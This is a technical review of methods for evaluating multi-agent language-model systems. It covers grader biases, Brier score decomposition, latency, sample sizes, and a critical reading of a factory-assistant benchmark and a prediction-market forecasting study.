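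Some studies find that graders have no bias towards longer answers, or a bias against them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders with one set of instructions and found correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' uncontrolled summaries. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-5 gave lower scores to customer-service agents that wrote more. The differences may come from the instructions or the task, or length may matter most when answers are otherwise hard to tell apart, as the summaries were. Answers from different arrangements of the same model may often be hard to tell apart too, so a low bias measured on easier pairs is weak evidence that the bias will be low for them.

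Giving the grader a correct answer to compare against seems to help a great deal. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 open-ended exam questions and graded one another. On the questions with detailed grading criteria, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut a measure of agreement between graders from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. With the full grading standard, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but comparing the models that wrote them gave no sign that graders preferred length itself.

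Order and formatting can also sway a grader. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and did not allow a tie, the grader's choice changed for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the prompt layout. Allowing ties and asking for an assessment on each criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Soumik found that four of his five graders strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. Asking a grader the same question twice won't reveal these biases. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts but had the strongest position bias of the 21 graders.

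Raw agreement with people can flatter a grader too, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human raters on 84.9% of a set of answer pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the 84.9% leaves out.

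Experimenters can check their own grader for length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses pairs with a known better answer and calculates the grader's accuracy when that answer is longer minus its accuracy when it is shorter. A value near zero suggests little length bias. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which evaluates a multi-agent system for maintaining documentation, reports results for all pairs and separately for pairs in which neither answer is more than twice as long as the other. If an arrangement wins only on the full set, length may be responsible. But its answers may also be longer because they contain more necessary facts, and the restricted set would then hide a real advantage. Asking every arrangement for answers of the same length from the start avoids some of this ambiguity.

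### Scoring probabilities

Some tasks ask for a probability instead of a statement. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's agents, for example, forecast the outcomes of yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives 0.25. Calculating it doesn't require a grader, and a forecaster can't expect to improve it by exaggerating. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$.

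Two teams can get the same Brier score for different reasons. To separate them, sort the forecasts into bins. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in bin $k$, $\bar p_k$ their average, $\bar o_k$ the share of those questions that turned out yes, and $\bar o$ the share of yes outcomes overall. Then

$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES},$$

$$\text{UNC} = \bar o(1-\bar o), \quad \text{REL} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar p_k - \bar o_k)^2, \quad \text{RES} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2.$$

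UNC depends only on the questions. REL is the calibration error, which is low when events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. RES measures discrimination, meaning how well the forecasts separate questions that turn out yes from those that turn out no. (The equation is exact if all forecasts in a bin are the same and approximate otherwise.)

Suppose a team forecasts 100 questions, half of which turn out yes. It gives 0.9 to 50 questions, of which 80% turn out yes, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 20% do. UNC is 0.25, REL is 0.01 and RES is 0.09, so $B$ is 0.17. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.1 with 0.2 would remove the calibration error and lower $B$ to 0.16. Experimenters can learn such a correction from earlier questions. Changing the two forecast values would not improve discrimination, because that requires better judgement about which questions belong in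 which group.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that debate and an average of independent forecasts had the same calibration error (0.020), so debate's worse Brier score came from weaker discrimination.

These components are noisy in small samples. With 100 questions in ten bins, each bin holds about ten outcomes, and their average will often differ substantially from the true probability. REL squares these differences and counts them as calibration error. Given the amount of discrimination in this experiment, a perfectly calibrated team would have an expected REL of about 0.015. The five arrangements ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, so most of their measured REL may have been noise.

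### Latency

Latency is the time from the question to the final answer. A call can start only after the calls whose output it reads have finished. If call $c$ takes $d(c)$ seconds, and processors are always free, it finishes at

$$T(c) = d(c) + \max_{c' \to c} T(c'),$$

where the maximum is over the calls $c'$ that it reads from, and is zero if there are none. The latency of the whole system is therefore the length of its longest chain of calls that must wait for one another.

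If a team has four agents and every call lasts one second, independent voters finish in 1 second because none of them waits for another. Shared memory written in turn takes 5 seconds, since the four agents and an evaluator run one after another. Central broadcast takes 2 seconds, one for the four simultaneous replies and one for the hub. A pipeline takes 4 seconds because its four agents run in sequence. A debate that combines criticism and revision takes 3 seconds, one for each round (draft, revise and vote), because the calls within a round can run in parallel.

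| Arrangement | Unlimited parallel hardware | One call at a time | One processor, four calls batched in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 1 s | 4 s | 1.5 s |
| Shared memory, in turn | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Central broadcast | 2 s | 5 s | 2.5 s |
| Staged pipeline | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Debate with voting | 3 s | 12 s | 4.5 s |

Debate is faster than the pipeline on unlimited hardware but takes three times as long when calls run one at a time. Extra processors remove the wait for a free machine, but not the wait for another agent's text. A pipeline gains nothing from them because each stage needs the previous stage's output, whereas debate gains a lot because its twelve calls need only three rounds. With two processors, each debate round would take 2 seconds and the whole debate 6, still slower than the pipeline.

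Batching usually gives times between those in the first two columns. When a model generates text, a graphics processor spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and one load can serve several calls. Four calls in a batch therefore take longer than one call but usually less time than four calls run one after another. If a batch of four takes $b$ seconds, the vote takes $b$, broadcast $b + 1$ and debate $3b$. Debate is faster than the pipeline only if $b$ is below 4/3. Long prompts reduce the benefit of batching because reading input already keeps the processor busy, and debate has by far the most input in the token ledger.

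Calls also vary in length, and a parallel round lasts as long as its slowest call. Suppose each call independently takes 1 or 2 seconds with equal probability. A four-stage pipeline then averages 6 seconds. A round of four parallel calls takes 2 seconds unless all four take 1 second, which happens one time in sixteen, so it averages 1.94 seconds, and three debate rounds average 5.8. If every call took exactly 1.5 seconds, the pipeline would still take 6 seconds but debate would take 4.5, so the variation in this example cuts debate's lead from 1.5 seconds to about 0.2.

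The program that connects the agents can also add delay, which ranged from milliseconds to almost half a minute on a trivial question in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*. A published latency is therefore hard to interpret without the number of processors, the batching settings and the software used. Both the median and a high percentile are worth reporting, because users notice occasional long waits.

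### How many questions

Suppose one arrangement really succeeds on 50% of questions and another on 40%. If each gets its own random set of questions, the number needed per arrangement is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6\,]}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (the test's power). Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

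Running the same questions through both arrangements is more efficient. Some questions are hard for everyone and others easy, and a paired comparison removes that variation. Score each question +1 if only the first arrangement succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. If the average is $d$ and the share of questions with exactly one success is $D$, the variance is $D - d^2$, and

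$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - d^2)}{d^2}.$$

| Questions on which exactly one arrangement succeeds | Questions needed, one comparison | Questions needed, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 652 |
| 30% | 227 | 386 |
| 20% | 149 | 253 |
| 10% | 71 | 120 |

The first row assumes that success in one arrangement is independent of success in the other. Even then, pairing halves the number of different questions needed, because both arrangements answer the same 384. Arrangements that run the same model will probably fail on many of the same questions, so they belong further down the table. A small pilot can estimate $D$.

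The last column corrects for making multiple comparisons. Five systems make ten pairs, and if ten independent tests each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the required number of questions by about 70%. Experimenters can limit this increase by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. If they test four arrangements only against the independent vote, they need just four tests, and the correction raises the 149 questions in the third row to about 212 instead of 253.

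Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made ten paired comparisons of Brier scores on 100 questions. In their main test, none of the differences was significant at the 5% level, even before correction for multiple comparisons. They estimate that detecting a difference between the worst arrangement and each of the other four after correction would take about 500 questions, and that most of the remaining pairs would need up to about 2,500. These estimates assume that the true differences equal the observed ones. The largest differences in a small sample tend to be exaggerated, so more questions could be needed.

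All these numbers are calculated as if the questions were independent. Wen and colleagues asked 20 questions about each of eight gearbox components, and an arrangement that handles one question about a component well may also handle the others well. If the paired differences for questions about the same component have a correlation of 0.1, the 160 questions provide about as much information as $160 / (1 + 19 \times 0.1) \approx 55$ independent ones. Adding components would then help more than adding questions about the same eight.

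## Two head-to-head comparisons read closely

Wen and colleagues tested all four arrangements as factory assistants, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested a pipeline, a debate and three other arrangements as forecasters. Debate came first and the pipeline third in the factory study, while the pipeline came first and debate fourth in the forecasting study. The difference in tasks probably explains part of this disagreement, but both rankings are based on few questions, and in each study most of the winner's lead comes from a single category.

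### The factory benchmark

Every agent in the factory study ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Wen and colleagues wrote 32 questions in each of five categories, four for each of eight gearbox components. They supplied fixed video segments and correct part labels, so mistakes by the camera system could not affect the results. Under fixed rules, an answer succeeded if it contained all the required information and agreed with the knowledge base. The router in the last column is part of the assistant that Wen and colleagues propose.

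| | Shared memory | Central broadcast | Staged pipeline | Debate with voting | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31.25% | 12.50% | 23.13% | 59.38% | 90.63% |
| Assembly | 15.63% | 46.88% | 22.88% | 37.50% | 43.75% |
| Part attributes | 78.13% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 96.88% | 96.88% |
| Maintenance | 37.50% | 25.00% | 6.25% | 12.50% | 21.88% |
| Fault handling | 56.25% | 46.88% | 62.50% | 50.00% | 62.50% |
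| **Overall success** | 43.75% | 40.63% | 41.70% | 51.25% | 63.13% |
| Latency | 3.53 s | 3.58 s | 3.54 s | 6.97 s | 0.71 s |
| Energy per success, as published | 3.23 kJ | 2.94 kJ | 4.12 kJ | 11.47 kJ | 2.05 kJ |
| Energy per success, pooled | 2.6 kJ | 2.4 kJ | 2.3 kJ | 4.6 kJ | 1.3 kJ |

Each of the four arrangements beat the other three in at least one category. The router beat all four only on general questions, and on maintenance it did worse than shared memory and broadcast.

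Debate succeeded on 82 of the 160 questions, shared memory on 70 and broadcast on 65. Treating the results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +18 points for debate's 7.5-point lead over shared memory. A paired analysis might narrow that interval, but it needs results for each question, and Wen and colleagues report only totals by category. Accounting for the similarity of questions about the same component would widen the interval.

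Most of debate's lead comes from the general questions, which account for 9 of its 12 extra successes over shared memory and 15 of its 17 over broadcast. On the other 128 questions, the four designs were practically tied, with 63 successes for debate, 61 for broadcast, 60 for shared memory and 59 or 60 for the pipeline.

In Wen and colleagues' example of a general question, the worker asks whether there are any duplicates among the parts on the bench. The knowledge base has no entry for this, so the answer has to come from the list of detected parts. The router sent the question to its general agent, which read the list and answered correctly. The other systems either replied that they had found nothing in the knowledge base or misread the list. If many general questions are like this one, the category partly tests whether a system will answer without the knowledge base, and that could depend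 on the agents' instructions as much as on which agents read each other's messages.

It is also unclear how Wen and colleagues graded the general answers, which influence the ranking more than any other category and have the least explained scoring. They say they derived their success rules from the knowledge base, but they left the general questions out of their knowledge-base measure because those questions have no structured target there.

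Two of the pipeline's scores cannot be right. With 32 questions that each pass or fail, every score must be a multiple of 3.125%, but 23.13% would be 7.4 successes and 22.88% would be 7.3. They may be typing errors, since 22.88 is one digit away from 21.88 (7 successes) and 23.13 is one digit away from 28.13 (9 successes). Replacing both scores with nearby whole numbers of successes gives the pipeline a total of 66 to 68, still between shared memory and broadcast. The published average of 41.70% includes both impossible scores, so the errors occurred before the averages were calculated.

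The router's result is somewhat firmer. It leads debate by 19 successes, or 11.9 points, with an unpaired interval of about 1 to 23. But ten of those 19 are on general questions, and on the other questions its lead is 7 points, with an interval of about −5 to +19. The router's system also includes a safety checker that compares answers with the same knowledge base that the success rules come from. Wen and colleagues describe this checker as part of their own assistant and do not mention it in their descriptions of the four arrangements, so some of the router's lead may come from the checker.

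### Explanations without ablations

Wen and colleagues suggest that broadcast did well on assembly because every agent saw the current step at the same time. In their view, debate did well on part attributes because criticism sharpened the wording, but badly on assembly and maintenance because repeated criticism of a partly wrong premise added noise. They say the pipeline's scores were stable but moderate because its later agents could not correct an early error.

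Some of these explanations do not fit the results. Debate came second of the four on assembly, well ahead of the pipeline and shared memory. The pipeline ranged from 6.25% on maintenance to 93.75% on part attributes, the widest range of any system in the table. Its agents supposedly could not recover from early errors, yet it led the four on fault handling, where one might expect a wrong first diagnosis to hurt its results.

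The other explanations may be correct, but nobody has tested them. The usual test is an *ablation*, in which the experimenter removes one component and runs the system again. For instance, letting the debaters vote on their first drafts would show whether criticism helped on part attributes and hurt on maintenance.

Many of the category differences may also be due to chance. Four arrangements form six pairs, so five categories give 30 comparisons. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, only debate's lead over broadcast on general questions remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. Shared memory's lead over the pipeline on maintenance, 12 successes to 2, is weaker evidence than it would be on its own, because a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance somewhere among 30 comparisons than in a single one.

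### Energy, latency and the quality scores

The published energy figures make debate appear to use about four times as much energy as broadcast. Wen and colleagues report energy per successful answer for each of five categories, and their overall figure is the plain average of the five. Debate succeeded on only 4 of 32 maintenance questions, at 46.11 kilojoules per success, and that category contributes four-fifths of the sum behind debate's overall figure of 11.47 kilojoules. Averaging the ratios gives the most weight to the category with the fewest successes.

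The pooled row in the table divides total energy by total successes. For debate, multiplying the figure in each category by the number of successes and adding the results gives about 376 kilojoules, which divided by 82 successes is 4.6 kilojoules per success. This assumes that the category figures include the energy spent on failed answers, as their size suggests. Pooling moves the pipeline from third place to first among the four, just ahead of broadcast. Wen and colleagues call broadcast's energy use high, although their own average for it is the lowest of the four.

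Even 4.6 may be too high. The maintenance figure implies that debate used 5.8 kilojoules per maintenance question, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 in the other categories, even though its maintenance answers took no longer than its others. Assuming one success instead of four would lower this to 1.4, in line with the other categories. If the energy calculation used the wrong number of successes, debate's pooled figure would be about 3 kilojoules.

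The router's latency and energy are hard to reconcile. On general questions it used about 0.64 kilojoules per question and took 0.58 seconds, an average of about 1,100 watts above idle. Shared memory used almost the same energy over 2.79 seconds, or about 230 watts, presumably on the same graphics processor. Wen and colleagues sampled power five times a second, which gave them about three readings per router answer, but coarse sampling alone should not produce a fivefold difference on average. One of the router's two figures probably covers work that the other leaves out. The router may be faster than debate, since it makes far fewer calls, but the reported tenfold advantage needs checking.

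Judging by their latencies, the other systems seem to have run most of their calls one after another. Broadcast took as long as the pipeline, although only broadcast's agents can work in parallel. Broadcast would probably have been faster on several processors. Wen and colleagues attribute shared memory's latency to its evaluator, but the pipeline, which has no evaluator, took 0.01 seconds longer.

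Two of the quality scores do little to distinguish the systems. GPT-4o gave every system a perfect 5.00 for safety in every category. The score for agreement with the knowledge base is meant to penalise listed high-risk phrases, but the list was empty in these runs. Precision was therefore 1 for any answer that contained at least one phrase from the knowledge base, and the score mainly measured how many kinds of attribute the answer mentioned. The router's higher score (19.12%, against 16.79% for broadcast) is thus weak evidence of stronger factual alignment, which is how Wen and colleagues interpret it.

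On part attributes, the success rules and the GPT-4o grades rank shared memory and broadcast in opposite orders. Shared memory passed 25 of 32 questions with an average accuracy grade of 2.16, while broadcast passed 23 with a grade of 3.91. Either some answers that passed the rules would seem poor to a reader, or GPT-4o marked down correct ones. Debate's result is more convincing because it passed 31 questions and had the highest accuracy grade of the four, at 4.12.

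The benchmark's largest gap is that it lacks two baselines, an independent vote and a single agent without a router, so it cannot show that any of the four arrangements was better than one ordinary call. When He and colleagues ran debate, a shared blackboard and a coordinator on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of them beat a compute-matched vote on any of six shared-information benchmarks. Debate's lead in the factory might also disappear against such a vote. The vote would need some source of variety, however, because with the deterministic decoding that Wen and colleagues used, copies with identical instructions would all give the same answer.

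### The forecasting study

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events. All resolved between October 2025 and April 2026, after the model's training data ended. The questions covered six subjects and the whole range of market prices, because on near-certain questions every arrangement would have given almost the same forecast. Each agent could look up the market's description and its price history, up to a cutoff more than 24 hours before the outcome, but could not search the web.

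The baseline was an *independent ensemble*, in which three agents forecast separately and the program averaged their probabilities, the numerical counterpart of an independent vote. In the debate, three agents read one another's forecasts and revised their own over two rounds, with no vote described. The pipeline had one stage each for research, analysis and forecasting. In the *orchestrator* arrangement, a planner split the question into parts, sent them to specialists and combined the results. This resembles central broadcast, except that a broadcasting hub sends everyone the same material. In *consensus alignment*, three agents revised until their forecasts were within 0.05 of one another or three rounds had passed. None of the arrangements used shared memory.

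| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged pipeline | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus alignment | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | none | none |

As the last row shows, none of the five arrangements beat the market price. The agents could see that price, so a program that copied it would have done at least as well as any of them without calling a model. *Alpha*, a measure from the companion paper *Foresight Arena* (2026), is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, and it ranged from −0.001 for the pipeline to −0.028 for consensus. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the negative values to the agents' lack of web search, which kept them from following the news as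 traders could. The ranking therefore mostly shows how much accuracy each arrangement lost by moving away from a good forecast it already had. It might look different if the agents had information that the market lacked.

None of the ten pairwise differences is firmly established. On the 94 questions for which every arrangement produced a forecast, the smallest p-values were 0.075, 0.080 and 0.082, all from comparisons with consensus alignment. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran a bootstrap, redrawing the questions at random many times to see how much the result varied. The 95% intervals excluded zero for the same three pairs, but no 99% interval did, and the 99% level is closer to what a correction for ten comparisons requires. The ensemble and the orchestrator differed by only 0.0002 on the shared questions.

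The sample was too small by the researchers' own standard. According to their power analysis, taken from the companion paper, detecting a difference of 0.02 requires about 350 questions per arrangement, and the ensemble and the pipeline differ by only 0.006. For comparison, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 1,417 questions in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* that can detect differences of 0.004.

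### A few questions decide the order

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the three questions on which the arrangements disagreed most. One was whether the oil price would reach a $100 low in April, which it did. The market probability was 0.587. The pipeline forecast 0.85, the ensemble 0.58 and the orchestrator 0.55, but debate forecast 0.12 and consensus 0.15. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think the debaters talked one another out of a correct minority view.

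This one question accounts for more than half of debate's deficit against the ensemble. Debate's squared error on it was $(1-0.12)^2 = 0.774$, and the ensemble's was $(1-0.58)^2 = 0.176$. Averaged over 100 questions, the difference adds 0.006 to debate's Brier score, out of a total gap of 0.011.

Another of the three questions was whether Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination. Four arrangements gave forecasts between 0.83 and 0.87, close to the market, while the consensus agents started with different forecasts and converged on 0.35. She was nominated. This question and the oil question together account for over 40% of the gap between consensus alignment and the ensemble.

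The token counts also suggest that consensus alignment lost accuracy on only a few questions. It used slightly fewer tokens than the ensemble, in which three agents each forecast once. Unless its calls were much shorter, its agents must usually have agreed in the first round and stopped. On those questions it would have behaved almost exactly like the ensemble, so the lost accuracy must have come mainly from questions where the agents kept talking. Those questions were presumably harder, so the result does not show that the extra rounds caused the errors. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have released the full traces, so someone could compare the agents' first forecasts with their last ones.

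The third question was whether the Buffalo Bills would win by more than 7.5 points. Four arrangements answered 0.50, in effect declining to forecast, while the pipeline answered 0.25, and the Bills did win by more than 7.5. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the pipeline's error to its last stage, which treats whatever the earlier stages wrote as evidence, even when they found nothing. That is plausible, but they chose the three questions because the arrangements disagreed widely on them, so the cases are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

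The scores by subject are uneven as well:

| Forecaster | Crypto | Economics | Entertainment | Geopolitics | Politics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged pipeline | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.100 | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.166 |
| Orchestrator | 0.081 | 0.205 | 0.177 | 0.190 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
| Debate | 0.086 | 0.241 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.143 | 0.166 |
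| Consensus alignment | 0.095 | 0.231 | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.166 |

The pipeline ranked first only because of its results on 16 economics questions. On the other 84, the ensemble's Brier score was about 0.005 lower than the pipeline's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that the arrangement may matter more when a question calls for structured numerical reasoning, though 16 questions are too few to establish this.

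### Predictions and outcomes

Before running the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each arrangement would do on calibration error and discrimination. They count three of the five predictions as upheld, including the debate prediction, which they mark as partial.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Their verdict |
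|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | moderate error, high discrimination | 0.020 | 0.110 | upheld |
| Debate | error and discrimination both fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | partly upheld |
| Orchestrator | low error, moderate discrimination | 0.025 | 0.112 | not upheld |
| Staged pipeline | both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | upheld only in its best case |
| Consensus alignment | very low error around the agreed value, very low discrimination | 0.026 | 0.094 | upheld |

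The count is generous. Consensus alignment had the lowest discrimination, as predicted, but it also had the worst calibration of the five. The prediction was for very low error "around the agreed value", and that qualification makes it hard to say what result would have refuted it. The prediction for debate concerns changes between rounds, but the reported scores cover only final forecasts. If the ensemble is used as a stand-in for the first round, discrimination fell from 0.110 to 0.100 and calibration did not change, which fits half of the prediction.

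The prediction about the pipeline could hardly have failed, because any result, good or bad, could be explained by how well the research stage had done. Testing it would require grading that stage separately and checking whether its quality predicts the final error.

The prediction for the orchestrator failed most clearly, because the orchestrator had poor calibration and the highest discrimination of the five. The paper's text says incorrectly that the orchestrator had the highest calibration error, when consensus alignment's was higher, and that the pipeline had the highest discrimination, when it came third. These mistakes matter less than the noise, which may account for most of the measured calibration error, so the calibration half of every prediction remains largely untested.

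### Is the pipeline worth its price?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plot cost against Brier score to find the *frontier*, the arrangements that no other arrangement matches or beats on both. The independent ensemble and the pipeline are on it. The orchestrator and debate cost more than the ensemble and were less accurate, and consensus alignment cost the same and was much less accurate. If the market price counted as an option, it would be the only one on the frontier, but most forecasting questions have no market to copy from.

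The ensemble's place on the frontier is the more dependable of the two. Debate costs more than twice as much as the ensemble, so it would have to be more accurate to be worth using, and nothing in the data suggests that it is. Other studies also support the ensemble. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging independent forecasts improved greatly on a single forecast, with diminishing returns after the first handful of forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three agents forecast 202 questions, first independently and then after reading one another's reasoning. When the three agents were copies of the same model, the discussion made the forecasts slightly worse, though not significantly.

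The pipeline's ranking is less certain. It cost $0.26 more per question and used 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble, for an improvement of 0.006 that could easily be noise. With the same number of tokens, the ensemble could have had nearly eleven agents.

Would eleven agents have caught up? Let $v$ be the average variance of a single agent's forecasts when it answers the same question repeatedly. The expected Brier score of an average of $n$ such forecasts then contains a term $v/n$, and nothing else in it depends on $n$. Going from three agents to eleven would lower the score by

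$$v\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{11}\right) \approx 0.24\,v.$$

To gain 0.006 this way, $v$ would have to be about 0.025 (a standard deviation of about 0.16), which seems high for one model at a temperature of 0.3. So if the pipeline's advantage is real, more sampling would probably not reproduce it, and the division into stages, or the longer reasoning it allows, may help. The obvious next comparison is a single agent with the instructions of all three stages and the same token budget. The study has no single-agent baseline, and it does not report latency for each arrangement.

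### Agreement and conflict between the two

In both studies, a system whose agents did not discuss their answers performed well for the resources it used. The router had the highest overall success in the factory and used the least energy, and the independent ensemble came close to the best forecasting score at little more than a quarter of the pipeline's price. Debate took about twice as long as the other three factory arrangements and used 2.3 times as many tokens as the forecasting ensemble. But neither study tested both the router and the ensemble, and an ensemble might have beaten debate in the factory too.

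The two studies rank debate and the pipeline in opposite orders, but this could be partly chance, because neither result rules out the other order. In the factory, debate led the pipeline by about 9.5 points, with an unpaired interval of about −1 to +20. In forecasting, the pipeline led debate by 0.017, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a difference of that size would take 1,120 questions.

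If the reversal is real, one likely reason is the form of the answer. Averaging probabilities has a guaranteed benefit. For forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with mean $\bar p$ and outcome $o$,

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2,$$

so the average forecast is never worse than the agents' average error, and it gains more the more they differ. If three agents forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the answer is yes, their squared errors average 0.117, while the error of their mean is 0.09. Discussion that draws the forecasts together reduces this gain, and the forecasts have to become more accurate to make up for it. Assembly instructions cannot be averaged. Someone has to choose or merge them, and reading the alternatives first may help with that.

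Agents also need something useful to tell one another. All the forecasting agents had the same market data, and criticism could not show them where the oil price would go. In the factory, a critic can point out that a draft omits a part's material or contradicts the manual, which may be why debate did so well on part attributes. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the role of information directly on 250 Polymarket questions. They gave each agent some shared documents and some that no other agent had, and let the agents exchange arguments with citations. Their system beat the strongest alternative by 13% in Brier score, and most of the gain from discussion disappeared when every agent read the same documents.

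Schneider and Schramm found no such benefit from splitting information among copies of one model. However, their information did not improve the forecasts even when one agent had all of it, so there was little to gain from sharing it. They did find an improvement of about 4% when the three agents ran different models and all had the same information (p = 0.017, uncorrected for the four conditions they tested). Different models may extract different things from the same material. Both head-to-head studies used a single model throughout, so their teams lacked that source of disagreement.

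Finally, the two debates used different procedures, with the factory agents voting at the end and the forecasting agents revising a number for two rounds. The models also differ greatly in ability. The factory agents' seven-billion-parameter model leaves out required details more often than Claude Opus 4.6 would, and a second agent can catch those omissions. Running the factory questions on a stronger model would show whether debate's lead depends on drafts that need a lot of correction.

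## Shared memory: when a common store helps

A common store helps most when agents know different things, because they can then learn something new from each other's posts. In the factory benchmark, every agent could look up the same manual, and shared memory came second of the four arrangements. Experiments by He and colleagues tested stores both on tasks where every agent sees everything and on tasks where each agent holds part of the facts. When the facts were split, the outcome depended mainly on what the agents posted. A board for open discussion scored 36.9%, while a system that relayed only facts scored 95.9%.

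### Design choices

Agents can post facts ("the river is just below the bridge"), arguments ("the bridge looks risky, so avoid West City") or answers ("East Town") to a shared board. A board may accept all three or only facts. He and colleagues also tried a gated board, on which an agent could post an analysis only after reading every fact.

Agents may write to the shared store in turn, when a controller picks them, or whenever they have something to add. LbMAS, presented in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025), uses a controller. The system in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) has no controller. Its agents take subtasks from a queue and, after finishing each one, post a compressed note called a gist, so no agent has to wait for a round to end.

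The simplest approach is for every agent to read the whole board, but this takes more compute as the board fills. A designer must also decide whether anyone may delete or correct a post, and who turns the final state of the board into an answer. The table compares these choices in LbMAS, Salemi and colleagues' request board, and He and colleagues' general-purpose board. On split-information tasks, He and colleagues varied what agents were allowed to post.

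| | Request board | LbMAS | He and colleagues' board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Requests, and replies about files | Whatever an agent's role produces | A result, a short rationale and references |
| Writers | The main agent, then any helper that volunteers | Agents that the controller picks each round | Any agent at any step |
| Reading | Helpers read requests, the main agent reads replies | The whole board | Up to eight messages per search or visit |
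| Clean-up | None | One agent deletes posts, another handles contradictions | None, and nobody can edit or delete |
| Final answer | The main agent | A deciding agent, or a vote by similarity | The answer with most backers, then highest confidence |

### A request board for data discovery

Salemi and colleagues designed their board for questions whose answer lies somewhere in a *data lake*, a large store of loosely organised files. It works in five steps:

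1. Before any question arrives, a model sorts the files into clusters by name. One file agent per cluster opens some of its files and notes how to load and process them.
2. The main agent reads the question. It can take up to ten actions, such as planning, running code or posting a request.
3. A request describes the data it needs, for example the likely column names, without naming a helper. Each file agent checks the request against its notes and decides whether to reply. A search agent does the same for general knowledge on the web.
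4. The helpers that reply name the relevant files and supply code for loading them.
5. The main agent writes a program that computes the answer.

The closest baseline is the same system with direct assignment, in which the main agent gives tasks to helpers by name. In a second baseline, a retrieval model picks five files for the main agent. These are average scores over three benchmarks:

| Model | Request board | Direct assignment | Retrieval |
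|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7.9% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 24.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.4% | 27.6% | 23.0% |

The board also found the right files slightly more often than direct assignment. Its advantage was largest in big collections. On astronomy questions over 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.95% with the board and 8.47% with direct assignment. (Salemi and colleagues call this a 211% improvement, but the score only slightly more than doubled.)

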